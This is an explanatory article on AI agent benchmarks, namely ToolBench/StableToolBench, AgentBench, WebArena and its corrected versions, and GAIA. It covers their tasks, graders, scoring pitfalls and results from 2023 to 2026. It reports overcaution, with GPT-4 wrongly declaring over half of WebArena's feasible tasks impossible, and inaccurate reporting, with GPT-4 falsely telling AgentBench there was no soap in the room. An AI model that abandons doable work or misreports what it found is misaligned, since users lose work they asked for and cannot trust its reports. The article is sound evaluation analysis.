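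The server made the scores steadier. With half of the working tools switched off, the score of GPT-3.5-turbo with DFSDT fell from 68.1% to 67.3%, which is within normal variation. A human reviewer found 90% of 50 simulated responses reasonable. But the simulated responses only have to be plausible. If an agent asks for today's temperature, GPT-4 Turbo can make one up, so StableToolBench tests whether an agent uses its tools sensibly, not whether its answer is true.

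Guo and colleagues also replaced the evaluator. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 voted on which test instructions were solvable, which cut the set from 1,100 to 765. GPT-4 Turbo then judged only whether the answer solved the task. With the change of judge and the simulated APIs, the models of 2023 scored as follows:

| Model | ReAct | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 46.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.2% | 58.5% |
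| ToolLLaMA, as first published | 33.9% | 46.6% |
| ToolLLaMA, corrected September 2024 | 48.2% | 54.6% |

The corrected figures come from the project's code repository, THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024). ToolLLaMA scored 8 points below GPT-3.5-turbo with DFSDT, whereas it had been slightly ahead in the original test. GPT-4 also finished behind GPT-3.5-turbo, but that order depended on the judge. With an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge, GPT-4 scored 69.7% and GPT-3.5-turbo 68.1% for the runs of February 2024. The team found that version unstable and replaced it, and GPT-4's score then fell by 11 points, putting it behind GPT-3.5-turbo.

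A year later, the same group replaced the simulator as well. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 requests and responses covering more than 7,000 APIs. They then wrote 158 new tasks for APIs that still worked, so they could compare real tools with simulated ones. Agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real APIs, but much lower when GPT-4o simulated them. A simulator can thus distort agents' scores even if its responses look reasonable to a human reader.

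When StableToolBench was run with an adapted version of MirrorAPI and GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o scored 32.0% with ReAct and 30.9% with DFSDT. ToolLLaMA scored 22.8% with ReAct and 22.9% with DFSDT. DFSDT's advantage had almost disappeared, which the team attributed to fewer API failures making the ability to retry less useful. This is plausible, but the 2024 server also hid most failures, and DFSDT still led there by 6 to 16 points. The change of judge probably contributed.

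The team also had GPT-4o grade the solvable tasks in some of the original runs, which Qin and colleagues had released. GPT-4 with DFSDT scored 18.5% and ToolLLaMA 8.2%, compared with published pass rates of 71.1% and 66.7%. Guo and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to a stricter judge, and noted that many tools had been failing during those runs. The filter also removed unsolvable tasks, which an agent could have passed because they were unsolvable. Most of the passes reported in 2023 do not seem to have been completed tasks.

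### ToolBench since 2024

ToolBench's documentation, in a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes it as a dataset for training models to use tools, and since March 2024 it has pointed users to StableToolBench for a stable server. The training data has remained more useful than the test. A solution path from 2023 still shows how to read documentation and chain calls together, even if the API it used has gone, and Guo and colleagues used the stored responses to fill their server and to train its successor.

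ToolBench is still used as a test mainly in the form of StableToolBench. *ParaTool* (2026), which trains knowledge of tools into a model's parameters instead of putting their documentation in the prompt, uses StableToolBench alongside the Berkeley leaderboard. Other papers cite the original ToolBench as a warning about live APIs. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) points out that interface changes often made ToolBench's tools unusable, and builds its own tasks on MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

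Simulation has drawbacks too. *SilentProbe* (2026) argues that when a benchmark simulates its tools, its claims of robustness are untested, and Guo and colleagues concede that MirrorAPI doesn't reproduce the connection failures that real agents have to handle. Some newer benchmarks deliberately reintroduce failures. *AutomationBench* (2026) copies the structure of real APIs, including their common error messages, but runs them on simulated databases. *I-PTC* (2026) uses ten simulated services, such as a calendar and a payment app, and makes some calls fail temporarily according to fixed rules. For tasks that change something, its grader checks the final state of the services, as τ-bench's does.

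## AgentBench and its eight environments

API-Bank and ToolBench both test API calls. AgentBench, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2023, runs the same models in eight environments. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, tested 27 models on 1,091 tasks. They limited the number of tasks because long interactions are slow. A full run takes about 13,000 requests to a model, roughly as many as MMLU.

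| Environment | Task | Metric | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answer questions about an Ubuntu system, or change it, with shell commands | Success rate | 144 |
| Database | Answer questions from a MySQL database, or change its records | Success rate | 300 |
| Knowledge graph | Answer questions from Freebase, a store of about 3 billion linked facts, with seven query tools | F1 | 150 |
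| Digital card game | Beat a simple program at Aquawar, a battle between two teams of four fish | 70% win rate, 30% damage dealt | 20 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Share of the explanation's key points found | 50 |
| Household tasks | Do a chore in a text game, such as cleaning a bar of soap and putting it on the countertop | Success rate | 50 |
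| Web shopping | Buy a product that fits a description from a simulated shop | Match with the description, from 0 to 1 | 200 |
| Web browsing | Choose the next click, menu option or text entry on a saved web page | Share of steps correct | 177 |

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, the shopping tasks from WebShop and the browsing tasks from Mind2Web. Liu and colleagues built the other five environments, though they borrowed some of the material. Aquawar came from a student competition at Tsinghua, and many of the database and knowledge-graph questions came from older question-answering sets.

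Three environments use a plain success rate, and the others give partial credit. F1, for example, lowers the score for both wrong and missing items in an answer. In the shop, the score depends on how many of the user's requirements the purchase meets. If the user asks for two attributes, one size and a maximum price, and the agent buys the right kind of product with only one attribute missing, it scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. A score of 60% in the shop therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the purchases met every requirement.

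The web browsing environment barely tests models as agents. A small language model first picks ten likely elements on the page, and the tested model then chooses among them in multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues graded each step separately against Mind2Web's reference sequences, because even the best models finished fewer than 10% of whole tasks. WebArena, which runs on working websites, tests the same skill more fully.

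### An operating-system task, turn by turn

Every operating-system prompt includes the same solved example of a run, in which the user asks how many files are in /etc, the directory where Linux stores its settings.

1. The model writes that it needs to see the files and runs a command that lists the directory. The scaffold returns the start of the list and a note that the rest was too long to show.
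2. The model writes that it will have to count with a script. It runs a command that prints one name per line and counts the lines. The system returns 220.
3. The model submits 220 as its answer, which ends the run and starts the checking scripts.

(The example is slightly wrong. The command also counts subdirectories, and the list includes entries such as cron.hourly, which is normally a directory, so 220 is not the number of files.)

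On a test task, the model has eight turns. Each task starts in a fresh, isolated copy of Ubuntu, where a script may first create the users and files that the task needs. At the end, a series of checking scripts runs. Each script receives the model's answer and the output of the scripts before it, and the model passes only if all of them succeed. When a task requires a change, such as making a set of files read-only, the scripts inspect the files, so the model may use any commands that work.

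People wrote or collected about half of the tasks. Eight annotators picked hard questions from 6,000 on Stack Overflow, the programming Q&A site, and spent about two hours turning each one into a task. GPT-4 wrote most of the other half, and the team kept the tasks whose reference solutions passed the checks. GPT-4 also scored highest in this environment, at 42.4% compared with 32.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Writing the tasks may have given it some advantage, as it may have for ChatGPT in ToolBench.

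### How Liu and colleagues calculated the overall score

Models generally scored much higher in the shop than elsewhere, so in a plain average the shop would have counted for too much. Liu and colleagues therefore divided a model's score in each environment, $s_i$, by the average score of all 27 models there, $\bar{s}_i$, and averaged the eight ratios:

$$\text{overall score}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{s_i}{\bar{s}_i}$$

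For GPT-4, the calculation is:

| Environment | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Digital card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household tasks | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

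The ratios add up to 32.06, and an eighth of that is 4.01. GPT-4 therefore did about four times as well as the average model, but the figure doesn't measure how close it came to solving the tasks. A perfect agent would score about 10.1, and that maximum depends entirely on how badly the 27 models did. More than a third of it would come from the puzzles, where the average was so low that each point adds almost nine times as much to the overall score as a point in the shopping task.

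The score also depends on which models the team included. Nineteen of the 27 were open models, which anyone can download and run, and most of them did poorly. If Liu and colleagues had taken their averages from the eight commercial models alone, GPT-4 would have scored 1.83 with the same answers. They fixed the 2023 averages for future use, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores, but any later overall score is still a comparison with the models of 2023.

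### The scores of 2023

GPT-4 scored 4.01, far ahead of Claude 2 at 2.49, the earlier Claude 1.3 at 2.44 and GPT-3.5-turbo at 2.32. The eight commercial models averaged 2.15 and the open models 0.51. The best open model, Meta's CodeLlama-34b, scored 0.96, less than any commercial model. Liu and colleagues saw this as evidence against recent claims that some open models had caught up with GPT-3.5-turbo or even GPT-4. However, they had too little computing power to test open models with more than 70 billion parameters.

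GPT-4 led in six of the eight environments. GPT-3.5-turbo beat it at web shopping and at the database tasks, scoring 36.7% on the latter to GPT-4's 32.0%. GPT-3.5-turbo had written many of the database tasks and reworded the instructions, which may have helped it. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is small for 300 tasks.

Some of the other results are based on very few tasks. For GPT-4's 78% on 50 household tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 87%. A model that won 15 of 20 card games could plausibly have a true win rate of 53% to 89%. These uncertainties carry over into the overall score. Solving three more household tasks would raise a model's overall score by more than 0.05, which is Claude 2's lead over Claude 1.3. Claude 2 also scored 0% on web browsing, where Claude 1.3 scored 25%, but this looks more like a problem with the prompt or answer format than a lack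 of ability.

Liu and colleagues concluded that high-quality training conversations make better agents, but their evidence depends on the two smallest sets of results, the puzzles and the card games. Vicuna-13b and Llama-2-13b share a base model, but Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Vicuna scored 0.93 and Llama 0.77. Without the puzzles, Llama would lead by 0.88 to 0.74. Without the card games as well, Vicuna would lead again, by 0.86 to 0.66. The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is weak support for it.

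Some of the difficulty of the puzzles may come from the host, GPT-3.5-turbo, which answered the tested model's questions and also decided which key points the model had found. Liu and colleagues reported that this measure of progress matched human judgment, though on two secondary measures the automatic evaluation was sometimes more lenient than people were, especially towards open models. Guo and colleagues later checked GPT-3.5-turbo's verdicts on ToolBench and found it a poor judge.

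### Why runs failed

| How the run ended | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, rightly or wrongly | 61.5% | 39.1% |
| Reached the turn limit or kept repeating itself | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| Invalid format | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Invalid action | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Exceeded the model's maximum input length | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues attributed invalid formats and invalid actions mostly to poor instruction-following. An agent's response has an invalid format if, for example, it explains a database command in ordinary prose without marking it as an action. The team saw running out of turns as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making over many turns.

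A household task illustrates weak reasoning. The agent had to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. GPT-3.5-turbo opened the first cabinet, found no soap, closed it, and then tried to examine the second cabinet without walking over to it. The environment returned a message that the first cabinet was closed. GPT-3.5-turbo apologised, opened the first cabinet again, and continued this way until the run ended. All of its actions were in the right format, but it had stopped following its plan.

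In one run, GPT-4 searched the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, then reported that there was no soap in the room. The game had no action for giving up, so it returned "Nothing happens". GPT-4 then found the soap on the countertop, washed it and put it back. The run would have counted as a failure if the game had accepted the report.

How often each type of failure occurs also depends on how strict the environment is. On the database, a single badly formatted reply ends the run, and 53.3% of runs ended that way. The card game allows five attempts at a legal move, but 38.5% of its runs still ended with an invalid format. In the household tasks, the scaffold replaces a badly formatted reply with the most similar allowed action, so no runs ended for that reason, although 64.1% ended with an invalid action. Running out of turns was most common in the puzzles, at 82.5%, but agents there keep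 credit for every key point they have found.

### One simple scaffold for every model

AgentBench uses a simple scaffold that follows the ReAct pattern, usually with one worked example. It has no search like ToolBench's DFSDT, and a model that fails a task can't learn from the failure and try again. Liu and colleagues chose this setup because it was the cheapest and most common way to run an agent. It also makes comparisons between models fairer, since no model gets a scaffold designed for it.

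Even a simple scaffold can favour some models over others, though. This one limits the history to about 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) by keeping the first message and removing the oldest of the rest. In a long task, an agent can lose the record of what it has already tried, even if the model could have read all of it. The scores are therefore best read as each model's performance with this scaffold, and may be well below what the strongest models could have achieved.

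### AgentTuning and the function-calling edition

Open models' poor results made AgentBench an obvious target for training. AgentTuning, a 2023 project with several members of the AgentBench team, trained a family of open models called AgentLM on several kinds of multi-turn task. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the largest, 70-billion-parameter AgentLM of 86.0% on household tasks, 37.7% on the database and 21.5% on the operating system. The household and operating system scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks in the original test (43 of 50 and 31 of 144), so the results probably come from that edition. If so, AgentLM scored higher than GPT-4 on household tasks and the database but only half as high on the operating system. Llama-2-70b, an open model of the same size, had completed 2% of the household tasks.

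*AgentRL* also introduced a new edition, AgentBench-FC, in which models act through function calls instead of writing actions as text. It keeps five environments and drops the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. The overall score is now the plain average of the success rates:

| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
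| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 54.3% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4% | 60.4% | 50.2% | 53.6% | 31.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 65.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | 69.0% | 68.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 38.3% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.1% | 55.8% | 33.8% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after AgentRL | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.0% | 51.7% | 58.6% | 70.4% |

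The gap between open and commercial models had narrowed considerably. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, came within 3 points of GPT-5.

These results can't be compared with those of 2023. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks in the original edition, while GPT-5 completed 65.4% in the new one and GPT-4o 28.3%. The newer models probably weren't worse at household tasks. In 2023 every model saw a worked example of the same type of chore, while Zhang and colleagues seem to have given a household example to only one small model, which failed to produce valid calls without one. The 2023 scaffold also repaired badly formatted replies. The new edition gives no partial credit for shopping tasks, which lowers those scores too.

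The last row of the table shows a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in the same five environments but on separate tasks. Its average rose by 33 points. On the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard, which it had not trained on, its overall score rose from 59.9% to 61.4%. Most of what it learned was therefore specific to AgentBench's environments and their tools. A smaller version trained only on the database tasks scored 73.9% on them but completed 0.2% of the household tasks. The larger model's 70.4% doesn't show that it is a better general agent than GPT-5 or Claude.

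The published scores do not form a continuous record from 2023 to 2026 because the two editions differ in environments, prompts, action formats and scoring. A plain average over five environments cannot be converted into a weighted score over eight. Steel.dev's *AgentBench* leaderboard (2026), an independent tracker, still ranks AgentRL's 70.4% first, but warns that entries from different versions of the test may not be comparable.

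## WebArena and tasks on working copies of websites

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in July 2023. It uses working websites rather than saved pages like those in AgentBench. When an agent submits a form, the site's database changes, later pages show the change, and the grader can check it.

### The sites

Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories to decide which kinds of site to include. They built four main sites from open-source software and filled them mostly with data from real ones:

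- an online shop, OneStopShop, with about 90,000 products
- a forum modelled on Reddit, with 127,390 posts in 95 sections
- a copy of GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, with 300 projects
- the management pages of an online shop, where the owner can look up orders, edit products and delete reviews

Agents can also use a map of the north-eastern United States, a calculator, a notepad, user manuals and a copy of the English Wikipedia from May 2023.

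On each main site, the agent starts logged in to an account with a history. Its shop account has more than 35 orders from the past two years, and its GitLab account maintains several popular projects. A user can therefore ask "When was the last time I bought shampoo", which a model can't answer from general knowledge.

Each site runs in a Docker container, a package of software and data that testers can run on their own machines. To reset a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a fresh one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Unlike ToolBench's live APIs, the sites don't change unless someone changes them.

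The tester has to carry out the reset, though, and Zhou and colleagues pointed out that many tasks don't need one because they only read data. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, object that changes from one task can persist into the next and affect its result. If an agent buys shampoo by mistake, for example, the grader's reference answer to the question about the last purchase is no longer correct.

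### What an agent sees and does

At each step, the agent receives the page's address, a list of open tabs and the content of the current tab. The tester chooses whether that content is a screenshot, the page's HTML, or its accessibility tree, a shorter outline of each relevant element's role, text and properties. In the tree, a button might appear as "[1582] Add to Cart". To press it, the agent writes "click [1582]", so it doesn't need to work out where on the screen the button is.

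The agent can also type, scroll, press keys, hover over an element, open, close and switch between tabs, and go to a URL or back to an earlier page. It ends the run with a "stop" action, which includes an answer if the task calls for one.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are instructions with blanks to fill in. One template is an instruction to create an account on one site that is identical to the user's account on another, and each pair of sites makes a new task. The team wrote the templates with some suggestions from ChatGPT. Some tasks require the agent to provide information, some to find a particular page, and the rest to change something, such as a setting or a post.

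### From an instruction to a verdict

One task tells the agent to post a question on the forum: "whether I need a car in NYC". A successful run might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the instruction, the rules, two worked examples and the accessibility tree of the forum's front page.
2. The model opens the list of sections and clicks on the one for New York, "nyc".
3. It clicks the button for a new post, types "Do I need a car in NYC?" and submits the form. The forum saves the post.
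4. The model issues the stop action.
5. The grading program finds the address of the newest post and checks that it contains "/f/nyc".
6. The program opens the post, extracts its text and checks that it contains "a car in NYC".

The program doesn't check how the agent reached the section, so an agent that typed the section's address directly would also pass. It doesn't check most of the post's wording either. "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would pass, although it isn't a question, while "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail.

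### The graders

For tasks that change something or end on a particular page, three of the researchers wrote programs like the one above. Each program finds the relevant content with a database query, a request to the site or a short script that reads part of a page. It then compares that content with the expected text.

For tasks that ask for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways:

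- **Exact match** requires the same text. The customer with the most cancellations is "Samantha Jones", and no other answer passes.
- **Must include** requires certain text but allows anything around it. If the user wants a customer's name and email address, both have to appear. An agent that listed every customer in the shop would also pass.
- **Fuzzy match** asks GPT-4 whether the answer means the same as the reference. If GPT-4 judges an answer partially correct, it scores zero.

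GPT-4 has a much smaller role in WebArena than ChatGPT had in ToolBench. It judges only 82 tasks, about a tenth of the total, and always has a reference answer. In 49 of the 82, the answer is a date or a length of time, so GPT-4 only has to recognise, for example, that "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes" are the same. It made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of this kind. Zhou and colleagues also checked 40 verdicts by hand and agreed with 39.

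Some tasks are impossible. One is to find OneStopShop's contact number, which the site doesn't give, and the correct response is "N/A" or an equivalent. The published percentages imply 36 impossible tasks, or 4.4% of the benchmark. An agent that gave up immediately on every task would therefore score about 4.4%, not far below the 5.05% that Google's text-bison-001 scored.

### GPT-4 and the instruction to stop

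The prompt told agents to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible. Zhou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was giving up too often and ran the test again without that sentence. In all of these runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action:

| Model | Told to stop at impossible tasks | All tasks | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
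| GPT-4 | No | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 8.75% | 6.44% | 58.33% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.16% | 6.06% | 8.33% |
| text-bison-001 | Yes | 5.05% | 4.00% | 27.78% |

GPT-4 wrongly called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible when the prompt included the sentence. Without it, GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks but recognised 12 fewer impossible ones, for a net gain of 22 tasks.

Giving up early was not GPT-4's main problem, however. It had abandoned about 426 feasible tasks with the sentence and completed only 101 feasible tasks without it, so at least three-quarters of the abandoned tasks still ended in failure.

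The same sentence helped GPT-3.5, which completed 71 tasks with it and 50 without it. Impossible tasks account for 18 of the 21 extra successes, so the gain came mostly from GPT-3.5 giving up more often. A comparison between two models can depend heavily on one line of the prompt, since GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 3 percentage points with the sentence and 8 without it.

The scaffold limited both models to 30 steps and ended a run early if the agent kept repeating an action on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row. At each step, the model received the instruction, the current page and its own last action, but no earlier pages. In one task, the agent must find the walking and driving times between two places. When it finds the second, the page showing the first is no longer in the prompt.

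Other failures had less to do with memory. GPT-4 typed "DMV area" into the same search box until it ran out of steps, even though the accessibility tree showed the text was already there. When a user asked for the best-selling product of 2022, GPT-4 took its answer from the front page of the shop's management site, which ranks products by recent purchases. The correct answer was in a report the agent would have had to generate.

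GPT-4 was also inconsistent on similar tasks. In one analysis of 61 templates, it completed every task from only four of them. Some of this inconsistency reflects differences in difficulty within a template. For example, one template covers both copying a single GitLab project and copying every project that belongs to Facebook.

### The human score

Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 133 (78.24%), taking 110 seconds per task on average. They received largely the same instructions as the models, including the sentence about impossible tasks, so their score is most comparable to GPT-4's 11.70% rather than its best score.

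People can score higher than the students did. Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the 37 failures to a misread instruction, an incomplete answer or an incomplete action, such as giving a customer's name without the email address. A more careful person could have avoided many of these. *VideoWebArena* (2024), which added video tutorials to WebArena's sites, found that people completed 82.6% of a small sample of WebArena tasks without a tutorial and 93.1% with one. So some of the students' failures were probably due to unfamiliarity with the sites.

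*WebATLAS* (2025) cites the 78% as evidence that many WebArena tasks can't be done. The students' mistakes don't support that reading. Some tasks are faulty, but finding them requires checking the tasks and their graders, because a person can also fail a task that can be done.

The score doesn't represent ordinary users either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an average person may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a project's code), while computer science students usually do. The sample was also small. The score's 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 84%, without allowing for differences between the five students and a larger group.

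### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Steel.dev lists most of the later figures below, which the teams reported for their own systems:

| Date | System | Model and scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | WebArena's own agent | GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 14.4% |
| April 2024 | SteP | High-level plans written by people | 33.5% |
| September 2024 | Agent Workflow Memory | Reusable routines drawn from earlier runs | 35.5% |
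| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge | GPT-4 Turbo, with a second role as judge of possible actions | 45.7% |
| December 2024 | ScribeAgent | Qwen2.5-32B trained on private workflow data, plus GPT-4o | 53.0% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | OpenAI's computer-using agent, based on GPT-4o and trained by reinforcement learning | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | CUGA | IBM's scaffold with an undisclosed model | 61.7% |
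| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5, plus a tool for finding items on the screen | 68.0% |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 with prior information about the sites | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro for planning, plus a 72-billion-parameter model for locating items | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 with a tree search | 73.2% |
| May 2026 | cotomi Act | NEC's scaffold, which compares several possible actions before each step | 75.7% |

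WebTactix's developers report a success rate of 74.3%, but they exclude 13 of the 812 tasks. Its 594 successes are 73.2% of the full set. The table omits Jace.AI, a company that reported 57.1% in August 2024 without disclosing its model. If that result is accurate, agents reached OpenAI's level about five months earlier than the table shows.

By 2026, small open models could do nearly as well as Operator had in January 2025. Steel.dev lists a score of 56.3% for WebChallenger, which combines the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4-32B with a 7-billion-parameter model that describes images.

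*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) notes that SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent all had site-specific prompts about page elements and navigation. cotomi Act's own prompt only clarified the format of answers. Site-specific prompts can save an agent from exploring, which was one of GPT-4's weaknesses, so the other four scores may overstate how well those systems would do on unfamiliar websites.

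Grading differs too. *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, while the original benchmark used one GPT-4 verdict. Oyamada and colleagues found that the automatic grading marked some failures as successes and some successes as failures, and had three people check every verdict. Their 75.7% is probably a more accurate measure of what their agent did, but such a check might also have changed other systems' scores.

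cotomi Act's scaffold addresses the sort of mistake GPT-4 made with the search box. After each action, it can tell the model in plain language what changed on the page, such as that a "Submit" button has appeared. In a separate test on 82 tasks with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, these descriptions raised the success rate from 40.6% to 53.3%. Using them in place of old pages in the agent's history also cut the number of input tokens per step from 23,900 to 6,300, with about the same accuracy. The agent could therefore keep a record of its earlier steps without filling the prompt with whole pages.

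On the tasks from the human study, cotomi Act scored 80.4% and the students scored 78.2%. That difference is too small to show that the agent is better, because the 95% interval for cotomi Act, about 74% to 86%, overlaps most of the students' interval. The two sets of tasks may also differ, since Oyamada and colleagues count 179 tasks and Zhou and colleagues count 170.

The human-study tasks also seem easier than the rest. When Oyamada and colleagues recalculated other systems' scores on them, SteP rose from 33.5% to 40.8%, CUGA from 61.7% to 64.3% and OpAgent from 71.6% to 74.9%. Comparing an agent's score on all 812 tasks with the human score of 78.24% therefore puts the agent at a disadvantage. On the shared tasks, the best agent scored about the same as the students by May 2026.

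### WebArena-Lite and WebArena Verified

Faults in the benchmark mattered more as agents improved. GPT-4 failed 86% of the tasks, so a few dozen grading errors hardly changed the overall result. For an agent that completed 75% of the tasks, the same number of errors could account for a large share of the failures.

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of longer tasks on the same sites, reports that vague instructions in WebArena often led graders to reject reasonable answers. It also criticises tasks that leave the answer format unclear. Under exact matching, an agent can find the right information and still fail because it added a few words.

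One response was WebArena-Lite, a quality-checked selection of 165 WebArena tasks from 2024. *WebATLAS* used it because of its higher quality, as did the earlier projects WebRL and Plan-and-Act. It is cheaper to run, but its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above because the selection changes the mix of tasks.

A team at ServiceNow, a business software company, instead kept all 812 tasks, corrected them, and described the work in *WebArena Verified* in late 2025. The team reviewed every task, reference answer and grader, rewrote ambiguous instructions, replaced the graders that checked for a piece of text, and removed the GPT-4 judge.

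The new graders use two records of each run. The first is a structured reply in which the agent states whether it was retrieving data, changing something or finding a page, and whether it succeeded. The second is a log of the traffic between the browser and the site. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, a user asks for the number of successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns a list that labels the months "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The grader converts them to full names in lower case, converts the counts to numbers, and compares the result with the reference answer.

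For a task that changes something on a site, the log records the browser's requests and the site's responses. Other researchers can use these records to grade the run again later without setting up the sites.

The corrections can lower scores as well as raise them. ServiceNow describes a case in which the user wants some data and the agent opens the right page but never reports what is on it. The original grader checked only the page and passed the agent. The new one fails it because the agent's reply describes the task as navigation. But the stricter format also requires the agent to categorize its work correctly, so an agent could do what the user wanted and still fail.

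For the one baseline agent tested, *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives, which are correct runs that the grader marks as failures. The resulting rise in score is smaller than 11 points. If the old graders had wrongly failed 100 of the 812 runs, an 11% reduction would restore 11 of them and raise the score by 1.4 points. Fewer false passes would offset some of that gain. The new version also reports confidence intervals and an average that gives each template equal weight, regardless of how many tasks it has.

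OpenAI has tested its own models on the corrected version. *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports scores of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. These are lower than the best scores on the original benchmark at the time, but OpenAI used different models and a different scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show whether the corrected tasks are harder. To isolate the effect of the new graders, a team would have to score the same runs with both the old and new graders.

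A harder subset, WebArena Verified Hard, is meant to make testing cheaper, but its reported size varies. *WebArena Verified* puts it at 137 tasks, and ServiceNow's documentation puts it at 258. A score on this subset is therefore difficult to interpret unless the testers state which tasks they used.

Even self-hosted sites depend on someone keeping the files available. *Web$hell* (2026) could test only 789 of the 812 corrected tasks because the Wikipedia copy needed for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded. File size is another obstacle, since the original GitLab package alone exceeds 100 gigabytes. In February 2026, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* announced packages up to 92% smaller.

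### WebArena-Pro

Kerboua and colleagues built a successor with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted sites, including versions of a messaging service, a music player and a flight search. Each task has its own template, and the tester's software resets the sites before every task so earlier mistakes don't carry over. The agent needs information from audio or video in 79 of the tasks.

To pass a task, the agent has to meet every requirement on a list. If a requirement has one unambiguous result, a program decides whether the agent met it. For other requirements, when a program finds a failure, the check goes to a second program, which looks for patterns in the agent's actions, and then to a language model. These later graders can accept unusual but correct solutions that the first program rejected. They also skew errors toward wrong passes, because they can overturn a failure but not a pass.

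OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best score, 62.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma4 31B, running in a simpler general-purpose scaffold, both scored 30.3%. The models and scaffolds both differed, so the gap doesn't show how much each contributed.

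## GAIA and questions that need many steps to answer

GAIA consists only of questions, each with one short answer that a program can check, whereas WebArena's graders often have to inspect a website to find out what an agent did there. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues published the 466 questions in *GAIA* in November 2023. The team came from Meta, AutoGPT and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents look for the answers on the live web and in attached files, using whatever tools their developers give them.

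Many benchmark designers at the time were looking for tasks that were increasingly hard for people, such as professional exams. But GPT-4 already scored 86.4% on MMLU, where people without specialist knowledge score 34.5%. Mialon and colleagues therefore chose tasks that are easy for people to understand but take a series of accurate steps to finish. They compared this to proof of work in computing, where a result takes a lot of effort to produce but almost none to verify.

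The team released the answers to some of the questions, the validation set, so that developers could test their own agents. It withheld the answers to the rest, the test set, which Hugging Face uses to score agents on a public leaderboard. The paper lists 166 validation questions and 300 test questions, but published results use 165 and 301.

| Level | Steps and tools | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
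| 1 | Up to about 5 steps, at most one tool | 53 | 93 |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps, several tools | 86 | 159 |
| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 26 | 49 |

### Two questions and the steps they need

A Level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori* in early 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The person who wrote it took eight minutes and recorded these steps, some of them combined here:

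1. Search for the NIH and open its website.
2. Search the site for "h pylori acne" and switch to clinical trials.
3. Open the matching trial and check that it ran from January to May 2018.
4. Switch to the table view, scroll to the actual enrolment and read off the answer, 90.

The full record has eight steps, more than the usual limit for Level 1. The levels are loose categories, and an agent may take different steps.

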